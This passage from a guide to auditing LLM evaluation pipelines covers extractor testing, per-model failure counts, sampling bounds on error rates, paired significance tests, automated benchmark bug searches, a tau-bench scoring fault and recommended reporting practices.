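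### Save the replies and the stop reasons

For every item, the pipeline should save the exact prompt, the raw reply, the generation settings, the extracted answer and the reason generation stopped. When a reply is empty, the stop reason shows whether the model finished normally, ran out of tokens or had its reply blocked by the provider. Failed requests should be recorded in a separate field, because the extractor may otherwise treat error messages as replies, as happened with SecEval.

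The saved prompt should be the text the model received after all templates and edits, because the code that turns the question file into that text can have bugs. For agents, which act through software tools, the record should also include every tool call and its result.

### Count the failures for each model

The next step is to count parse failures, truncations, refusals, empty replies and failed requests separately for each model. An overall rate can hide a problem with a single model. If 30% of one model's replies are unreadable and the other nine models have none, the overall rate is only 3%.

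These counts don't include wrongly extracted answers, but the distribution of extracted answers can reveal some of them. If a test's correct answers are spread evenly over four letters but the extractor returns A for 90% of one model's replies, something is probably wrong. An unusually large number of 3s among a judge's scores is also suspicious, because 3 might be a default value.

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how often each judge chose A on the two comparison tasks. The median was close to 50% on both, but one result was 4.5%. It came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's unfinished run on the preference task, where 43% of the replies were malformed, so parsing caused the low figure rather than a preference for B.

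### Test the extractor on known answers

A programmer can test an extractor on replies whose correct reading is already known. The tests should include answers in many formats, as well as refusals and empty or contradictory replies. The table shows the results of applying the regex `ANSWER:\s*([A-D])`, ignoring case, to seven invented replies to the constellation question, where the right answer is C.

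| Reply | Should return | Regex returns |
|---|---|---|
| "ANSWER: C" | C | C |
| "\*\*Answer:\*\* C" | C | nothing |
| "Answer: (C)" | C | nothing |
| "Answer: B. No, it's a W. Answer: C" | C | B |
| "Answer: both B and C" | nothing | B |
| "Answer: cannot be determined" | nothing | C |
| (empty) | nothing | nothing |

The regex handles two of the seven replies correctly. The sixth reply is the most worrying, because the pattern reads the "c" in "cannot" as the answer C and gives full marks to a model that declined to answer. Whether the fourth reply should count as C depends on the benchmark's policy on corrections, which the evaluator has to choose in order to write the test.

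Parsers for judge outputs should be tested the same way. A test set for a 1–10 scale should include "10", "7–8", "11", valid JSON without a score, and a refusal in prose.

Real replies, once available, make better tests than invented ones. Evaluators should add every misread reply they find to the test set, so that the tests catch the error if a later change to the extractor brings it back.

### Baselines that should score badly

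An evaluator can also check that the pipeline gives low scores to fake models that always answer A, always return an empty string or always pick the longer response. A high score for any of them means that the test rewards something other than the ability it is supposed to measure.

The first version of JudgeSense failed this check because always answering "A" scored 100%. In the current version, the same strategy scores 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested simple rules, such as choosing the longer response or the passage that shares more words with the query, and found none that beat chance.

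The right baseline is often higher than random guessing. On the coherence task, guessing evenly among five ratings would match the human label 20% of the time, but always answering 4 matches it 34.8% of the time. The best of 25 judges matched it 45.2% of the time, which is about 25 percentage points above random guessing but only about 10 above always answering 4.

An automatic check should fail if it can't read the data it is meant to inspect. Otherwise a renamed column could leave the check with nothing to examine, and it would report no errors. JudgeSense follows this rule in the 32 checks it runs whenever the data changes, which look for faults such as duplicate items and contradictory labels.

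Even so, checks catch only the faults that someone thought to look for. While rebuilding the benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues introduced several new faults, including an assignment of prompt wordings that gave away the answer, and each one passed every check not specifically designed to detect it.

### Score the replies a second way, then read a sample

Running a second extractor on the same replies helps locate errors. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person has to read the reply to find out which. The second extractor should work differently from the first, such as a language model alongside a regex, because two similar regexes will miss the same replies. Publishing both a strict score and a tolerant one uses the same idea.

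Reading also sets a limit on the errors that remain. Suppose the true error rate is e. The chance that a random sample of n replies contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5% and solve for e, we get the upper limit at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Replies read, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 80 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

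If a check of 300 sampled replies finds no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%. Reading 300 replies at 20 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If the sample contains three errors, the estimated error rate is 1% and the upper limit rises to about 2.6%. In the cybersecurity audit, a human check of 80 random grading decisions by GPT-5.4 found no errors, which rules out error rates above about 3.7%.

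A purely random sample wastes most of the reading on easy replies. Suppose two extractors disagree on 500 of 10,000 replies. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 of the disagreements. It is better to sample the two groups separately and combine the results by size:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

The main extractor's overall error rate is w₁e₁ + w₂e₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of replies on which the extractors disagree and agree, and e₁ and e₂ are the main extractor's error rates in each group. Suppose the extractors disagree on 5% of replies. A reader checks 100 disagreements and finds the main extractor wrong on 60, then checks 300 agreements and finds no errors. The estimated overall error rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 0%, or 3%. The error rate among agreements could still be as high as 1%, which would add 0.95 percentage points to the estimate.

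The sample should include replies on which the extractors agree, because both extractors may share a fault. It should also include answers marked right.

### Compare the error rates across models

The 1% limit applies to the whole collection of replies. If the 300 replies include only 30 from each of ten models, 30 clean replies from any one model are consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% for that model.

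This matters because equal errors usually preserve a ranking and unequal errors can reverse it. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 78%, and the extractor gives no undeserved credit. If it misses 6% of right answers from both, they score 75.2% and 73.3%, so A still leads. If it misses 6% of A's right answers but only 1% of B's, the scores are 75.2% and 77.2%, and B leads. In general, the order reverses when

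a(1 − mₐ) < b(1 − m_b)

where a and b are the true accuracies, with a larger than b, and mₐ and m_b are the shares of right answers that the extractor misses.

Reading 300 correct answers from each model would turn up about 18 misses for A and 3 for B, a difference too large to be explained by chance. With 30 answers from each, the expected counts are about 2 and 0, which is weak evidence of a difference. To save time, an evaluator can focus on the models whose ranking matters most or those with the most disagreements.

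### Recompute the ranking

The evaluator can now rescore the saved replies under four defensible policies, using either strict or tolerant extraction and either counting unreadable replies as wrong or dropping them. If A beats B in all four rankings, the comparison doesn't depend on those choices. Otherwise, the evaluator should report that it does, and the bounds on unreadable replies show how uncertain the result is.

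Software can do the recalculation, but a person has to choose the policies and write them into the code. Berriche and colleagues point out that no program can work out from a benchmark's files whether a related answer deserves partial credit or which names for an attacker count as the same.

Sampling error also needs checking at this stage. Comparing two models' separate confidence intervals makes ties look more common than they are, because it ignores that both models answered the same questions. Suppose A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and B gets 780. Their 95% intervals are each about ±2.5 percentage points, so they overlap. But if the models differ on only 60 questions, with A right on 40 and B on 20, the difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 points, which excludes zero.

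Ayyagari recommends a paired test of this kind for neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Ayyagari also warns that if two models beat a reference model 80% and 78% of the time, both are clearly better than the reference, but this doesn't show that the first is better than the second.

### Automatic searches for faulty questions

Reading every question and scoring script in a large benchmark would take weeks, so researchers have built tools that flag suspicious ones. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics from educational testing to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then reviews the flagged questions and gives reasons, and people make the final decision. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

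Some of these flaws were matching errors. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before one benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward, though a single example doesn't show how far rankings usually move.

A cruder filter did much worse in the cybersecurity audit. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions based on majority disagreement among models, then had an automated verifier check 998 of them against authoritative sources. Only 238, or 23.8%, had wrong reference answers. Another 653 were false alarms, and the rest remained unresolved. The tests and definitions of a flaw differ, so the gap between 84% and 23.8% doesn't measure how much better the Stanford method is. The false alarms show that flagged questions need to be checked before the answer key is changed. Neither percentage measures how many flaws the filters missed.

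Methods that look for odd questions are also poorly suited to finding faults that affect a single model. For example, RedSage-Bench's newline setting harmed only Qwen3.6, so no particular question would have stood out. Counting each model's failures would have exposed the fault immediately.

BenchGuard has language models read the benchmark itself. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave a model each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and computing environment, and had it look for contradictions among them. In one scientific task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script searched for the name "Foscarnet", so a correct answer would fail. Several rounds of human review had missed this error, and the benchmark's developers later confirmed it along with 11 other defects.

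The better test of BenchGuard used 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had reviewed independently. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues.

| Auditor | Issues matched exactly, of 24 | Findings | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54.2%) | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50.0%) | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (45.8%) | 114 | $0.53 |
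| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (37.5%) | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33.3%) | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 (83.3%) | 383 | $14.38 |

The five models found different problems, so running all of them helped much more than choosing the best one. It also produced a long list of 383 findings, including duplicates, of which 272 did not match any expert revision. Sorting those 272 took under an hour. Most were warnings about debatable choices or minor points, but 24, from five tasks, looked like real inconsistencies.

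Some of the 272 findings were real problems that the experts had missed. For example, one reference program silently removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged the removal, but the expert review missed it. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and someone who understands the subject still has to check each finding. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

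### A scoring function that overwrote the evidence

Some faults lie in how two pieces of code fit together, even though each looks correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports one found while using τ-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools that change a database of orders. A scoring function then compares the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced, and checks the agent's messages for required text.

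τ-bench's scoring function builds the reference database by resetting the agent's database and running the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in τ-bench's own program, which uses the first result and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's code scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the code compared that solution with itself, and nearly every agent passed.

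Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 episodes, but had saved every tool call and replayed them on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Original success (%) | Corrected success (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 | −33.6 |
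| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 | −33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from leading Qwen3.7-Plus by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points to trailing it by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen models are too close to rank. The results come from only 30 tasks, but the fault clearly affected both the models' absolute scores and how they compared.

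Chen tested the faulty set-up with an episode in which the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and the set-up graded the database as correct. This test became one of eight checks. Three use known answers: doing nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must pass. The other five test whether scoring has side effects. For example, scoring an episode twice must give the same verdict, and the order of scoring must not change the results.

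Chen tested the checks by deliberately breaking the scoring function in 21 ways and running each broken version on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and an artificial example. The broken code demonstrably behaved differently from the correct code in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of these. They raised no false alarms on the repaired function.

The three misses were the same fault in each setting. The broken function suppressed its internal errors, so the check for error handling had no error to examine and recorded "not applicable". The JudgeSense rule would count that result as a failure. It would also sometimes flag correct code, but a person could resolve those cases quickly.

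Chen wrote all the broken versions, so the result of 54 out of 57 can't be used to estimate how many unknown faults the checks would catch. Two of the three settings also share the same scoring code. The method did not transfer when Chen tried it on a second, independently built benchmark. It needs a program that can create a fresh environment, record the database's state and call the scoring function on demand, and not every benchmark supports this.

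### Faults in the audit itself

An audit is also a pipeline, and it too can fail without a visible error. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested five safety benchmarks on two open models with 7 billion parameters. They edited the questions and measured whether the scores changed. Changing the style of the option labels, for example, should make little difference. An unchanged score makes the benchmark look robust, but the score will also stay the same if the edit never reaches the model.

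On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the code stored the new label style in a data field. The researchers had updated an old prompt builder to read that field, but a newer scoring file contained its own prompt builder, which did not.

| Benchmark | Prompts unchanged, old builder (%) | Prompts unchanged, actual scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.2 | 100 |
| BBQ | 1.8 | 100 |

An auditor who checked the old builder would have concluded that the edits worked almost every time. Auditors can avoid this mistake by comparing the text that the scorer sends to the model before and after the edit.

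Li and colleagues found parsing faults as well. On TruthfulQA, their original regex could parse only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's replies, and the code marked the rest as wrong. An edit that made the replies easier or harder to parse therefore looked like a change in the model's knowledge. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, the code marked the stereotypical sentence as correct. Mistral-7B's score of 99% therefore meant nearly the opposite of the excellent fairness it seemed to show.

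Of the seven faults the researchers describe, six were in the original code, and they introduced the other in a repair. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test on toxic language, requested the model's 50 most probable next tokens and looked for two labels among them. On most items neither label was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common class. Changes to the labels and wording then had an effect of exactly zero. The researchers noticed the fault only when they looked at the saved probabilities.

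One proposal sets six requirements that a result should meet before anyone relies on it. For instance, if a regex does the scoring, it must be able to parse at least 95% of replies. Fewer than 20% of edits may leave the prompt unchanged, and the score on unedited prompts must clearly beat a trivial baseline. Qwen's 34.0% on BBQ failed the baseline requirement because guessing gives 33.3%.

Li and colleagues list three of the six requirements as implemented, one as partly implemented and two as proposed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have met all six, because two requirements didn't exist in code yet. They also chose the thresholds themselves and tested them only in this small study.

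One practical proposal is to keep a public log of every bug. Each entry records the misleading number, the affected results, the fix, the scores before and after, and whether the bug was there from the start or was introduced by another fix. Each entry also includes a test that fails on the old code, because a test that passes on both versions can't show that the fix works.

### What to report

Published papers leave out much of what an outside auditor needs. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it described five things: the benchmark version, the software around the model, the generation settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. The papers on older tests weren't scored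 on surrounding software, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the agent papers would average 0.36 without that item.

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. One auditor scored all twelve papers, so the averages are rough. A high score means that a reader could try to repeat the evaluation, but the evaluation can still contain a bug.

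Moghadasi and Ghaderi also offer a template that software can fill in after each run. It counts refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong final states, but has no entry for unreadable output, so evaluators should add one. AgentBench, the agent paper with the highest score, already counts invalid formats separately.

Berriche and colleagues propose a "pipeline card" for each task in a benchmark, covering the data, prompt, generation settings, extractor, scoring rule, denominator policy and known weaknesses. It is easy to leave something out of a card, as their own example does. For predicted CVSS vectors, it specifies that unreadable replies stay in the average but not what error each one is assigned, and a larger assigned error can lower the score a great deal.

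Ayyagari proposes running judges at least five times with the provider's caching turned off, and publishing every run's scores as well as the flip rates. Five runs is a compromise between reliability and cost. If an answer wins none of five runs, its underlying chance of winning could still be as high as about 45%. Five runs also cost five times as much as one, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model, but a burden when someone is comparing hundreds of prompts and judging is the main expense.

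The checklist below labels a practice "tested" if a study has shown it exposing or correcting a misleading result, and "proposal" if nobody has yet measured whether it does.

| What to report | Source | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw replies, exact prompts and stop reasons | Berriche and colleagues | Tested for replies and prompts; stop reasons are a sensible addition | Storage, and care with private or harmful text |
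| Unreadable, truncated and refused items for each model, and how they count | Berriche and colleagues; Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Tested: exposed a score of 100% based on two replies | A few lines of code |
| The extractor's code, with scores under other defensible rules | Berriche and colleagues | Tested: the choice of rule changed scores and rankings | Little, if the replies are on file |
| A pipeline card for each task | Berriche and colleagues | Proposal | Writing and upkeep |
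| Five or more judge runs, without caching | Ayyagari | Repetition tested with ten runs; the minimum of five is a proposal | At least five times the judging cost |
| Results from judges in two model families | Ayyagari | Tested: fewer expected results held up | A second set of judge calls |
| A paired test for models with close scores | Ayyagari | Tested: many neighbouring ranks were unresolved | A little computing time |
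| Run date, environment digest and inference cost | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Proposal | Almost nothing once software records them |
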